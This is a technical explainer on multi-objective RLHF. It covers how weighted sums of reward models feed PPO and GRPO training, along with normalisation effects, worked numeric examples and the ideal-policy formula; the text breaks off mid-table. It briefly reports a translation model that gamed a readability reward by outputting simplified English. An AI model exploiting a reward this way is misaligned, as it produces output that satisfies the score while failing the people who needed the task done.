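# Multi-objective RLHF with a weighted sum of reward models: how it works, what it costs, and why its trade-offs are fixed at training time

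## What is multi-objective RLHF, and why use several reward models?

Multi-objective reinforcement learning from human feedback (MORLHF) trains a language model to do well on several measures of quality at once, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Developers build a separate reward model, a network that scores responses, for each measure. They then multiply each score by a fixed weight, add the results, and use reinforcement learning to train the language model to give responses with a high total. The method extends ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses a single reward model. Developers used ordinary RLHF to turn text predictors into assistants such as ChatGPT. In MORLHF, each choice of weights produces a different model, which keeps the same balance between the measures after release.

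### RLHF with one reward model

The standard RLHF recipe for language models follows *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT. InstructGPT started from GPT-3, a model that had learned only to predict the next piece of text on web pages.

The work began with supervised fine-tuning. Hired labelers wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers on about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model is the reference model, and all later training starts from it.

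Next came human comparisons. Labelers saw between four and nine responses to the same prompt and ranked them. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, each with a preferred response and a rejected one. From such pairs the team trained a reward model, a network that takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns one number, $r(x,y)$. The bridge between numbers and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It puts the probability that a person prefers $y^+$ to $y^-$ at $\sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training then minimises the average over all pairs of

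$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big),$$

where $y^+$ is the response the labeler preferred. If the network scores one response a full point above another, it predicts that people will choose it 73% of the time. The loss is 0.31 when the labeler did choose it and 1.31 when the labeler chose the other, so wrong predictions cost more and training corrects them. Only differences between scores enter the formula. Adding a constant to every score changes nothing, and Ouyang and colleagues used that freedom to set the average score of the labelers' own answers to zero.

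The last step is reinforcement learning. The language model, now called the policy and written $\pi$, produces responses to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. A reward model is only an imitation of human judgement, though, and a policy that chases its score without limit ends up exploiting its errors. The objective therefore includes a charge for moving away from the reference model:

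$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \right].$$

The expectation is over prompts and the policy's own responses. If the policy makes a response ten times as likely as the reference model did, the logarithm of the ratio is about 2.3 and the penalty is $2.3\beta$. The average of this log-ratio over the policy's responses is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the policy from the reference model, so the term is called a KL penalty. A large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to the reference model it started from.

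Labelers preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model, trained with this recipe, to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

### What a single score leaves out

Two labelers in the InstructGPT project agreed on which response was better about 73% of the time. Some of the remaining disagreement comes from carelessness or close calls, and some comes from people caring about different things, which more labelling can't fix. For example, helpfulness and harmlessness conflict when a user asks for something potentially harmful. Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness to the user during training, but asked labelers to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations, because that was what the researchers really cared about. They left the design decisions needed for a better arrangement to later work. The labelling priorities fixed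 the trade-off in the training data, and changing it afterwards would have required collecting new labels.

Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization*, illustrate the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness with a user who wants to lower their taxes. Advice on tax evasion would help but is illegal, while advice to move to a country with lower rates is harmless but useless to most people. The example somewhat overstates the conflict, since a competent accountant would satisfy both demands by suggesting lawful deductions. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, show the range of possible answers better. They asked a model with adjustable weights on helpfulness and harmlessness which animals one can hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model listed game from rabbits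 to bears. With equal weights, it gave a similar list and added advice to check local laws and obtain licences. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refused to answer.

Suppose 70 of 100 labelers prefer the plain list and 30 prefer the refusal. A single Bradley-Terry reward model that fits these votes perfectly scores the list $\ln(70/30) \approx 0.85$ points higher than the refusal. The gap would be the same if all 100 labelers were torn and each picked the list seven times in ten. We therefore can't tell from the scores whether the labelers form two groups with firm, opposite views or are all mildly undecided.

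Reinforcement learning then magnifies the gap. The policy that maximises the KL-penalised objective multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to one, a known result that *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses in its derivations. In the hunting case, the odds of the list against the refusal therefore grow by a factor of $(7/3)^{1/\beta}$. This factor is about 5 at $\beta = 0.5$ and about 4,800 at $\beta = 0.1$, where the answer that 30% of labelers wanted has almost vanished. The paper reports experiments at both values, so neither is unusual. Real training only approximates this ideal policy, but it pushes in the same direction.

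With separate reward models, the list scores higher on helpfulness and the refusal scores higher on harmlessness. The two scores still conflict, so someone has to decide how much each one counts, and any one language model trained on them reflects a single decision. But that decision is an explicit number, which a developer can change without collecting new labels.

Narrower questions also seem to produce better labels. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) collected two kinds of feedback on paragraph-length answers to factual questions. Some annotations marked specific faults (irrelevant or repetitive text, factual errors, and missing information), and others gave an overall preference between two answers. Annotators agreed with each other more on the specific faults, and both kinds of annotation took about six minutes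 per question. A reward model for completeness picked the right answer from a pair 70.9% of the time, compared with 57.2% for one trained on overall preference, where chance is 50%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the team derived the completeness pairs from the marked faults instead of asking annotators for them directly, but that probably doesn't explain all of the gap.

In the same experiments, training on a single reward for overall preference raised the average factuality score from 0.749 to 0.781 but lowered the relevance score from 0.513 to 0.482, a loss that would have been hidden from anyone watching only the overall reward. Training on three separate rewards raised factuality to 0.816 and left relevance at 0.513. When annotators compared the two trained models overall, they preferred the three-reward model in 30.5% of cases and the single-reward model in 24.5%,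 and called the rest ties. This modest advantage may not come only from using several reward models, because Wu and colleagues also gave rewards for each sentence or even smaller pieces, but gave the single reward only at the end.

The other reason to use several reward models is that users have different preferences. In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) argue that a single model cannot match everyone's preferences, and that settling the trade-offs before training leaves engineers responsible for them and makes the result less transparent. They therefore aim for a collection of models with different trade-offs, from which a user or an operator can choose.

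### Weights, weighted sums and the Pareto front

With $M$ objectives there are $M$ reward models, and each response receives a list of scores, $\mathbf{r}(x,y) = (r_1(x,y), \dots, r_M(x,y))$. The weight vector $\mathbf{w} = (w_1, \dots, w_M)$ holds one non-negative number per objective, and the numbers sum to one. Many papers call it the preference vector. Linear scalarisation means turning the list into a single number by a weighted sum:

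$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}(x,y) = w_1 r_1(x,y) + \dots + w_M r_M(x,y).$$

The table lists invented average scores out of ten for four candidate models. The last three columns show the weighted sum for three weight vectors, each written with the helpfulness weight first.

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | w = (0.8, 0.2) | w = (0.5, 0.5) | w = (0.2, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | **7.6** | 5.5 | 3.4 |
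| B | 7 | 6 | 6.8 | **6.5** | 6.2 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| D | 3 | 9 | 4.2 | 6.0 | **7.8** |

Model C is a poor choice whichever objective matters more, because model B is both more helpful and more harmless. B is said to dominate C. Moving between any two of A, B and D improves one objective and worsens the other. These three models form the Pareto front, the set of outcomes in which no objective can improve without another getting worse. Which of them is best depends on the weight vector, and as weight shifts from helpfulness to harmlessness, the winner changes from A to B to D. Every model on this front wins under some weights, but that is not true of all fronts.

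Nobody knows the true front for real language models. Rame and colleagues point out that a better starting model, better data or a better algorithm could always push it outwards. Published fronts are the best results from one training procedure, so comparisons between methods are meaningful only when the rest of the procedure stays the same.

MORLHF puts the weighted sum where RLHF had a single reward:

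$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\, \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \right].$$

Nothing else in the objective changes, so a team can reuse a working RLHF system, which is much of the method's appeal. The average of a weighted sum equals the weighted sum of the averages, so scoring each response this way is equivalent to ranking whole models as in the table, apart from the KL penalty. Requiring the weights to sum to one is a convention. Wu and colleagues used 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3, which sum to 1.1. Dividing these weights by 1.1 gives the same optimal policy as long as $\beta$ is also divided by 1.1, because the optimal policy depends on the size of the weights relative to one another and to $\beta$.

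The vector $\mathbf{w}$ is a constant in this formula. It is not an input to the policy, so the policy cannot adjust to a different $\mathbf{w}$, and offering users $K$ different balances requires $K$ full training runs.

### Where the idea came from

The problem of balancing several objectives is older than language models. A Markov decision process is the usual mathematical model of an agent that repeatedly observes a state, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. In 1982 White published a version with several objectives. By 2013 the literature on such problems was growing but scattered, and little of it explained why anyone should keep the objectives separate. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2013) set out three scenarios that justify a multi-objective method and sorted the existing algorithms by their assumptions. *From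 Preference-Based to Multiobjective Sequential Decision-Making* (2017) then connected problems with several objectives to problems in which the agent works from preferences instead of a given reward. MORLHF combines the two. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021; journal version 2022) is now the common reference for the field. The field's literature had already separated two tasks that recur in work on language models: finding one policy when the weights are known, and finding a set of policies that covers all the weights someone might later want.

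Papers on language models usually cite *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-objective Optimization* (Li, Zhang and Wang, 2019; journal version 2020) for linear scalarisation. Mukherjee and colleagues, for example, credit it with a linear scalarisation of RLHF, but it contains no language model and no human feedback. It studies the travelling salesman problem with several objectives, such as distance and safety, and describes the weighted sum as an already well-known approach. Li and colleagues trained one neural network for each weight vector in an evenly spaced series, (1, 0), (0.9, 0.1) and so on to (0, 1). They started each network from the finished parameters of its neighbour because training every one from scratch would have taken a very long time, so it was clear that covering many weights required a lot of training before anyone tried it on a language model.

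Language-model developers were combining reward models by 2022, when Glaese and colleagues added the score of a preference model to that of a model that detects broken rules. In June 2023, two papers studied the weights themselves. Wu and colleagues trained models under three different settings and obtained recognisably different answers. Rame and colleagues trained a series of models under different weightings, mainly as a baseline for their own method, which required less compute. Later papers continued to use MORLHF as a baseline, including those by Zhou and colleagues later that year and Lee and colleagues in October 2026.

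MORLHF has a broad and a narrow meaning, and some papers use both. *Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) first describes linear scalarisation as one plausible approach to MORLHF, so the term there covers RLHF with several objectives in general. A page later, "standard MORLHF" refers to the weighted-sum objective given above. Zhou and colleagues likewise discuss methods that merge separately trained models as MORLHF, but in their experiments they use the name only for reinforcement learning on a fixed weighted sum. From here on, MORLHF means only one reinforcement learning run on one weighted sum of several reward models, with weights that stay fixed throughout.

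## How does a weighted sum of reward models drive PPO training?

PPO, the algorithm that trains the policy in MORLHF, repeats a short cycle many times. The cycle differs from the one in ordinary RLHF only in how it calculates the reward.

### One training iteration

Besides the policy, the cycle needs the reference model, the $M$ reward models and a critic. The critic is a network, trained alongside the policy, that takes a prompt and an unfinished response and predicts how much reward is still to come. The reference model and the reward models stay frozen. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) points out that a fixed reward model gives the policy a target that does not change during training.

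Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. PPO treats each token $a_t$ as an action, and the prompt plus the tokens before it as the state $s_t$.

An iteration starts with a batch of prompts. The policy writes a response to each one, and every reward model scores every finished response. Some developers rescale the scores at this point so that no reward model has much larger numbers than the others. The weighted sum of the scores then becomes the reward for the last token, $T$, and every token also carries its own share of the KL penalty:

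$$r_t = \mathbb{1}[t=T]\;\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}(x,y) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}[t=T]$ equals 1 at the last token and 0 before it. The per-token logarithms add up to the logarithm for the whole response, so the total reward for a response is the quantity that the MORLHF objective averages.

PPO next works out an advantage for each token, meaning how much better things went than the critic expected. The usual formula is generalised advantage estimation (GAE):

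$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}.$$

Here $V(s_t)$ is the critic's prediction before token $t$, and it is set to zero once the response is finished. The term $\delta_t$ is the token's reward plus the change in the critic's prediction. The discount $\gamma$ shrinks later rewards and is usually 1 for language models. $\lambda$ controls how far back a reward is credited to earlier tokens. At $\lambda = 0$, a token's advantage is just $\delta_t$, which depends heavily on the critic being right. At $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 1$, it is the total reward from that token onward minus the critic's prediction, which is less biased but noisier. Lee and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.95. *T1* (2026), which trains agents to work in a computer terminal, sets it to 1, so the critic only has to predict the final score from the beginning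 of an attempt.

The policy update uses the ratio between a token's probability under the policy being adjusted and its probability when the response was written, $\rho_t = \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)/\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)$. PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\;\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big),$$

where "clip" cuts the ratio off at the two limits and $\epsilon$ is typically 0.2. Tokens with positive advantages become more likely and tokens with negative advantages less likely, but one batch can push each of them only so far. Finally, the critic moves towards the target $V(s_t) + A_t$ by minimising the squared error, and the next batch begins.

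### A three-token response, with numbers

Suppose the prompt is the earlier question about which animals one can hunt for fun, and the policy answers "Check local laws", where each word is one token. The helpfulness model scores the answer 0.5 and the harmlessness model scores it 1.5. With a weight of 0.5 on each score, the weighted sum is 1.0. The table uses $\beta = 0.2$, $\gamma = 1$, $\lambda = 0.95$ and invented critic predictions.

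| Token | Log-ratio to reference | Reward $r_t$ | Critic $V(s_t)$ | Surprise $\delta_t$ | Advantage $A_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.271 |
| local | −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.7 | −0.2 | 0.180 |
| laws | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.400 |

The last token, "laws", earns the weighted sum of 1.0 minus a penalty of 0.2, which is 0.8. The critic predicted 0.4, so the token's advantage is 0.4. The word "local" looked like a mistake when the policy wrote it, because the critic's prediction dropped from 0.7 to 0.4. But its advantage also includes 95% of the advantage of "laws", which gives −0.2 + 0.38 = 0.18. By the same rule, "Check" gets 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.18 = 0.271. All three advantages are positive, so the update makes all three words more likely.

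Suppose the policy gave "laws" a probability of 0.30 when it wrote the answer. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the objective for this token grows until the probability reaches 0.36 and is flat beyond that. The minimum in the formula keeps this cap from blocking corrections. If updates for other tokens had lowered the probability of "laws" to 0.20, the uncapped term would apply and the gradient could raise it again. Clipping only matters when training goes over the same batch more than once, since the ratio starts at 1. Lee and colleagues make four passes over each batch. The runs in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026) use each batch for a single update, so clipping never takes effect.

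The critic's new targets are 0.771, 0.88 and 0.8, all higher than its old predictions. After the update, it predicts higher values for answers like this one, so the same answer would get a smaller advantage next time.

### Only the sum reaches the policy

If the two reward models had swapped their scores, giving 1.5 for helpfulness and 0.5 for harmlessness, every number in the table would be the same. Likewise, under equal weights the score pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1) both produce a reward of 0.5, so the reward does not favor either response during PPO training.

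When two responses have the same total reward, their relative probability depends on the reference model. The ideal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that depends only on the total reward, so the factor is the same for both. If the reference model was three times as likely to give the helpful answer as the harmless one, the trained policy still is. Equal weights therefore make one point of helpfulness worth one point of harmlessness, but they don't guarantee balanced answers.

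Individual scores can also fall while the total rises. When Wu and colleagues trained on rewards for relevance, factuality and completeness, relevance climbed quickly for about 250 steps and then declined. Completeness did the opposite, and factuality rose throughout. They attributed this to competition between relevance and completeness, since adding information makes an answer more complete but may also add something irrelevant. Training already computes the separate scores, so plotting them to catch such changes takes almost no extra work.

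The sum also depends on the scale of each score. If two reward models both have a weight of 0.5, one whose scores run from −10 to 10 will dominate one whose scores run from −1 to 1. Lee and colleagues train the policy on the raw weighted sum, while MO-ODPO, one of the methods they compare with, first rescales each reward to between roughly 0 and 1. Dividing a score by a constant $c_m$ is the same as replacing its weight $w_m$ by $w_m/c_m$, so a weight of 0.5 may have quite different effects in different papers.

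### Rewards before the end: Fine-Grained RLHF

PPO can use rewards given at any token, not just the last. Fine-Grained RLHF (Wu et al., 2023), an early and unusually complete example of training on several reward models, also gives rewards before the last token.

The task was to answer ambiguous factual questions from Wikipedia passages supplied with the question. The team fine-tuned T5-large, a text-generating model from Google, on 1,000 worked answers. They then let it answer 2,853 further training questions and 500 development questions, and paid annotators to mark the faults. From these marks they trained three reward models, all built on a smaller network called Longformer:

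- The relevance model judges each sub-sentence, a stretch of text between commas, semicolons or sentence ends. It gives +1 if it finds the text relevant, coherent and not repetitive, and −1 otherwise.
- The factuality model reads the passages as well and gives each sentence +1 or −1.
- The completeness model gives the whole answer one score, which can be any number.

Each score goes to the last token of the text it judges. In this report's notation the combined reward for a token is

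$$r_t = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{L_m} \mathbb{1}[t=T^m_j]\; w_m R_m(x,y,j) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)},$$

where $L_m$ is the number of segments that reward model $m$ judges and $T^m_j$ is the last token of segment $j$. If every reward model judges only the whole response, this is the formula given earlier.

Wu and colleagues illustrate the weighted sum with the question of whether water boils quicker at high altitude. The sample answer starts with the false claim that it takes longer, then correctly explains that the boiling point is lower. With weights of 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness, the false sentence earns 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. The true sentence also earns the completeness reward, for a total of 0.3 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 1.1. A single overall reward of −0.35 at the end would penalize both sentences.

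Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) makes it matter where in the text each reward is placed. Wu and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.95$ for this task, so a temporal-difference error 20 tokens later adds only $0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$ of its value to a token's advantage. The reward for a sentence therefore mainly affects the advantages of the tokens in that sentence.

A second experiment in the same paper nearly isolates the effect of reward timing. It trained GPT-2 to be less toxic, using only rewards from Perspective, an automatic toxicity detector. One version scored the finished text, while the other rewarded each sentence for the drop in toxicity since the previous sentence. These drops add up to the final score apart from a constant, so both versions reward the same texts and differ only in when the reward arrives. The sentence-level version reached an average worst-case toxicity of 0.081,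 compared with 0.130 for the other, and its text was more fluent. The team tuned $\beta$ and $\lambda$ separately for each version, which makes the comparison slightly less exact, but the result suggests that timely rewards account for some of Fine-Grained RLHF's success on question answering.

Rewarding each segment separately also changes what the weights mean, because the formula adds up the segment rewards without dividing by the number of segments. An answer with ten faultless sub-sentences in four true sentences receives 3.0 points for relevance and 2.0 for factuality, although factuality has the larger weight. Wu and colleagues fixed the factuality weight at 0.5, tried values from 0 to 0.5 for the other two, and kept a combination under which all three rewards rose during training, rather than deriving the weights from a view of how much each quality should count.

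Errors in the reward models carry over into the weighted sum. The relevance model classified about 69.6% of sub-sentences correctly, and the factuality model about 77.8% of sentences. When the factuality model misclassifies a true sentence, the reward drops from +0.5 to −0.5, and the reward for a relevant sub-sentence is too small to offset that drop.

### One critic or one value head per objective?

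Wu and colleagues trained a single critic to predict the combined reward. Lee and colleagues gave each objective its own value head, a small output layer on top of the language model that predicts the future reward for that objective. They computed a separate advantage $A^m_t$ from each head and then took the weighted sum.

In principle the two designs give the same result, because GAE only adds its inputs and multiplies them by constants. Writing $r^m_t$ and $V^m$ for the reward and value of objective $m$,

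$$\sum_m w_m A^m_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} (\gamma\lambda)^l \Big[ \sum_m w_m r^m_{t+l} + \gamma \sum_m w_m V^m(s_{t+l+1}) - \sum_m w_m V^m(s_{t+l}) \Big].$$

The right-hand side is ordinary GAE for the summed reward with a critic equal to $\sum_m w_m V^m$. So the two designs give the same advantages whenever the weighted sum of the heads' values equals the single critic's value.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *MetaAligner*, subtract the KL penalty once from the weighted sum, while Ghari, Sciabola and Wang (2025), in *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards*, include it in every objective. Both methods give the same total if the weights sum to one. With weights that sum to 1.1, like those of Wu and colleagues, including the penalty in every objective would make it 10% larger.

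In the "Check local laws" example, suppose the helpfulness head predicts 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 before the three tokens and the harmlessness head predicts 0.8, 1.1 and 0.7. These average to 0.5, 0.7 and 0.4, the single critic's predictions. If both objectives include the KL penalty, the advantages are 0.0855, 0.09 and 0.2 for helpfulness and 0.4565, 0.27 and 0.6 for harmlessness. These average to 0.271, 0.18 and 0.4, the advantages in the table.

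Trained networks make errors, so their value estimates never add up perfectly, and separate heads may make smaller errors than one shared head. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) compared the two when training an image generator on three rewards, and separate heads did better on all three, though this is only indirect evidence about language models.

Separate heads become necessary when the combination is no longer a plain sum. Yuan, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization*, object that adding advantages lets a secondary goal overrule the main one. If a token has an advantage of −0.5 for correctness and +1.5 for brevity, and brevity has half the weight of correctness, the total is +0.25 and training reinforces a token that hurts correctness. Their method shrinks the conflicting brevity term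 so that it can weaken the correctness signal but never reverse it, which in this case would give a total of about −0.05. Whether the plain sum is at fault depends on what the developer wants. A weighted sum is meant to let a large gain on one objective offset a small loss on another, so it does not suit a developer who never wants to accept that trade-off.

### Normalising each objective separately

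Many PPO implementations normalise the advantages in a batch by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, which keeps the size of the updates steady. If this happens after the weighted sum, every objective shrinks or grows by the same factor and the balance between them survives. If it happens to each objective's advantages before the sum, each one gets its own factor:

$$\sum_m w_m \frac{A^m_t - \mu_m}{\sigma_m} = \sum_m \frac{w_m}{\sigma_m} A^m_t - \text{constant}.$$

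The effective weights are now $w_m/\sigma_m$. If both weights $w_m$ are 0.5 and the standard deviations are 2 for helpfulness and 0.5 for harmlessness, the effective weights are 0.25 and 1, so harmlessness has four times the influence of helpfulness per point of advantage.

Olaleye and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that when rewards are normalised over a batch, the update follows the gradient of the objectives weighted by $w_m/\sigma_m$. These weights drift during training. As the policy becomes consistently harmless, its harmlessness scores vary less, so $\sigma_m$ falls and the effective weight on harmlessness rises even though $w_m$ is unchanged.

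### Summing several rewards in GRPO

Normalisation matters even more in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a relative of PPO that became popular for training models to reason. GRPO has no critic. It samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt and uses the group's average as the expectation:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

All tokens of response $i$ share the advantage $A_i$, and the update applies PPO's clipping. With several objectives, $R_i$ is commonly the weighted or unweighted sum of the rewards.

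Adding the rewards before normalising preserves the chosen balance, but it also preserves arbitrary differences in scale. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) show in *MO-GRPO* that for uncorrelated rewards and large groups, the correlation between reward $m$ and the advantage is $\sigma_m/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the sum. With standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so the reward that varies less has little effect. They trained a small Llama model to translate English into Japanese with one score for accuracy and one for readability, which varied more. In one example, the trained model scored 0.99 for readability by returning a simplified sentence in English. Across the test set, accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60 while readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90. When they normalised each reward before adding, the scores were 0.66 and 0.69,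 and an AI judge preferred the translations to those of the untrained model 68.8% of the time, up from 35.6% with ordinary GRPO. However, they added the rewards without weights, and a smaller weight on readability might have prevented some of the damage.

A weight can't always help, because GRPO's division sometimes removes it. Suppose all responses in a group get the same main reward and differ only in a secondary reward $s$ with weight $c$. The advantage is then

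$$\frac{c\,(s_i - \text{mean}(s))}{c\;\text{std}(s)} = \frac{s_i - \text{mean}(s)}{\text{std}(s)},$$

and $c$ has disappeared. A weight of 0.01 has the same effect as a weight of 1. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports a case of this with agents that earned a small extra reward for predicting what they would observe next. Training collapsed at every coefficient tried over a tenfold range, and the coefficient made no visible difference.

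Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, identify another loss of information. With two responses and two rewards that are each 0 or 1, GRPO assigns advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 whether the responses' total rewards are 0 and 1, 0 and 2, or 1 and 2. So when one response meets neither goal, the other gets the same advantage for meeting both goals as for meeting one. Their method, group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization (GDPO), normalises each reward within the group, takes the weighted sum of the results, and normalises again over the whole batch. Before the batch normalisation, the pair with totals 0 and 2 gets −1.41 and +1.41.

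The drawback is that GDPO changes the weights from prompt to prompt. The table shows four responses to one prompt, with equal weights on correctness and format, before GDPO's batch normalisation.

| Response | Correct | Well formatted | GRPO advantage | GDPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| C | 0 | 0 | −1.50 | −1.37 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.37 |

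GRPO treats A and B alike, as equal weights imply. GDPO ranks the wrong but well-formatted answer above the two correct ones because good format was rarer in this group and so had a smaller standard deviation. GDPO also doesn't always separate responses that GRPO ties. If three responses score 1, 1, 0 on one reward and 0, 0, 1 on the other, and the weights are equal, GDPO gives all three an advantage of zero because the two normalised rewards are opposites and cancel. Liu and colleagues use these scores as an example and write that GDPO would yield non-zero advantages, which is incorrect when the weights are equal.

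GDPO nevertheless did well in the paper's experiments. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to call software tools averaged 32.8% accuracy over five runs with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and it formatted 80.7% of outputs correctly with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. On competition mathematics with a limit on answer length, a small DeepSeek model solved 29.4% of AIME problems after GDPO and 23.1% after GRPO. It had solved 29.8% before training, so GDPO shortened its answers with almost no loss of accuracy.

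Liu and colleagues attribute the gains to finer distinctions between responses, but one of their own results makes it doubtful that this is the whole explanation. Removing the division by the standard deviation from GRPO also yields finer distinctions, yet the tool-calling model trained this way never learned the format and scored 0%. The correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1, so scale may have mattered more. Ordinary GRPO boosts the format reward in groups where correctness is tied, GDPO boosts it in every group, and the version without division never does. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) likewise describes GDPO's normalisation as a form of implicit reward weighting.

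Correlated rewards cause a further shift that normalising each reward cannot remove. Suppose accuracy has weight 1 and brevity has weight 0.3, both normalised, with a correlation of 0.5. The covariance of brevity with the total is 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.8, because responses that score well on brevity also tend to score well on accuracy. Olaleye and colleagues tried to remove this shift by decorrelating the rewards before adding them. With three rewards, training reward was 3.8% higher than with GDPO, but accuracy on new problems was no better. Decorrelation can also turn a weight negative. In a mathematics task where accuracy and format scores were nearly identical, it trained the model to break the format, and the format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13.

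They also note that correlation needs no correction if the weights are meant to apply to the raw rewards, as the MORLHF objective defines them. It is then probably safest to measure each reward's spread once, on responses from the reference model, divide the reward by that constant throughout training, and normalise further only after adding the weighted rewards. The constants put the rewards on a common scale, and because they are fixed, the trade-off that the weights express stays the same throughout training.

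## What does a chosen weight do to the model's behaviour?

The formula for the ideal policy in the hunting example, which had a single reward, also holds for a weighted sum of rewards. It shows how a weight changes the probability of each response.

### The ideal policy for a given weight vector

For a single prompt, the policy must spread its probability over the possible responses $y$ so as to maximise

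$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

The weighted score $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}(y)$ equals $\beta\log e^{\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}(y)/\beta}$, so the two terms in the bracket merge into one logarithm:

$$-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}(y)/\beta}}.$$

The denominator is almost a probability distribution, except that it doesn't sum to one. Call its sum over all responses $Z$, and call the distribution that results from dividing by $Z$ $\pi^*$. The objective then becomes $\beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The policy has no influence on $Z$, and a KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$ itself:

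$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;e^{\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

Zhou and colleagues build their training method on this formula. Nobody can calculate $Z(x)$ for a real language model, because it is a sum over every text the model could write. MORLHF therefore uses reinforcement learning to approach $\pi^*$ step by step.

In a comparison of two responses, $Z$ cancels:

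$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi^*(y')} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')}\;\exp\!\left(\sum_m \frac{w_m}{\beta}\,\big[r_m(y)-r_m(y')\big]\right).$$

One extra point from reward model $m$ multiplies the odds of a response by $e^{w_m/\beta}$. Each reward model contributes its own factor because the exponential of a sum is a product. This is why some later methods multiply the probabilities of separately trained models.

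### Three responses, six settings

Suppose the reference model gives three responses to a prompt with equal probability. Response A scores 2 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, B scores 1.2 for both, and C scores 0 for helpfulness and 2 for harmlessness. With equal weights, the weighted sums are 1.0, 1.2 and 1.0. Dividing them by $\beta = 0.2$ gives exponents of 5, 6 and 5, so B is $e \approx 2.7$ times as likely as A or C. The table gives the ideal policy for this case and five variations, with the helpfulness weight listed first.

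| Setting | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = (0.5, 0.5), β = 0.2 | 21.2% | 57.6% | 21.2% |
| w = (0.8, 0.2), β = 0.2 | 87.9% | 11.9% | 0.2% |
| w = (0.8, 0.2), β = 1 | 50.7% | 34.0% | 15.3% |
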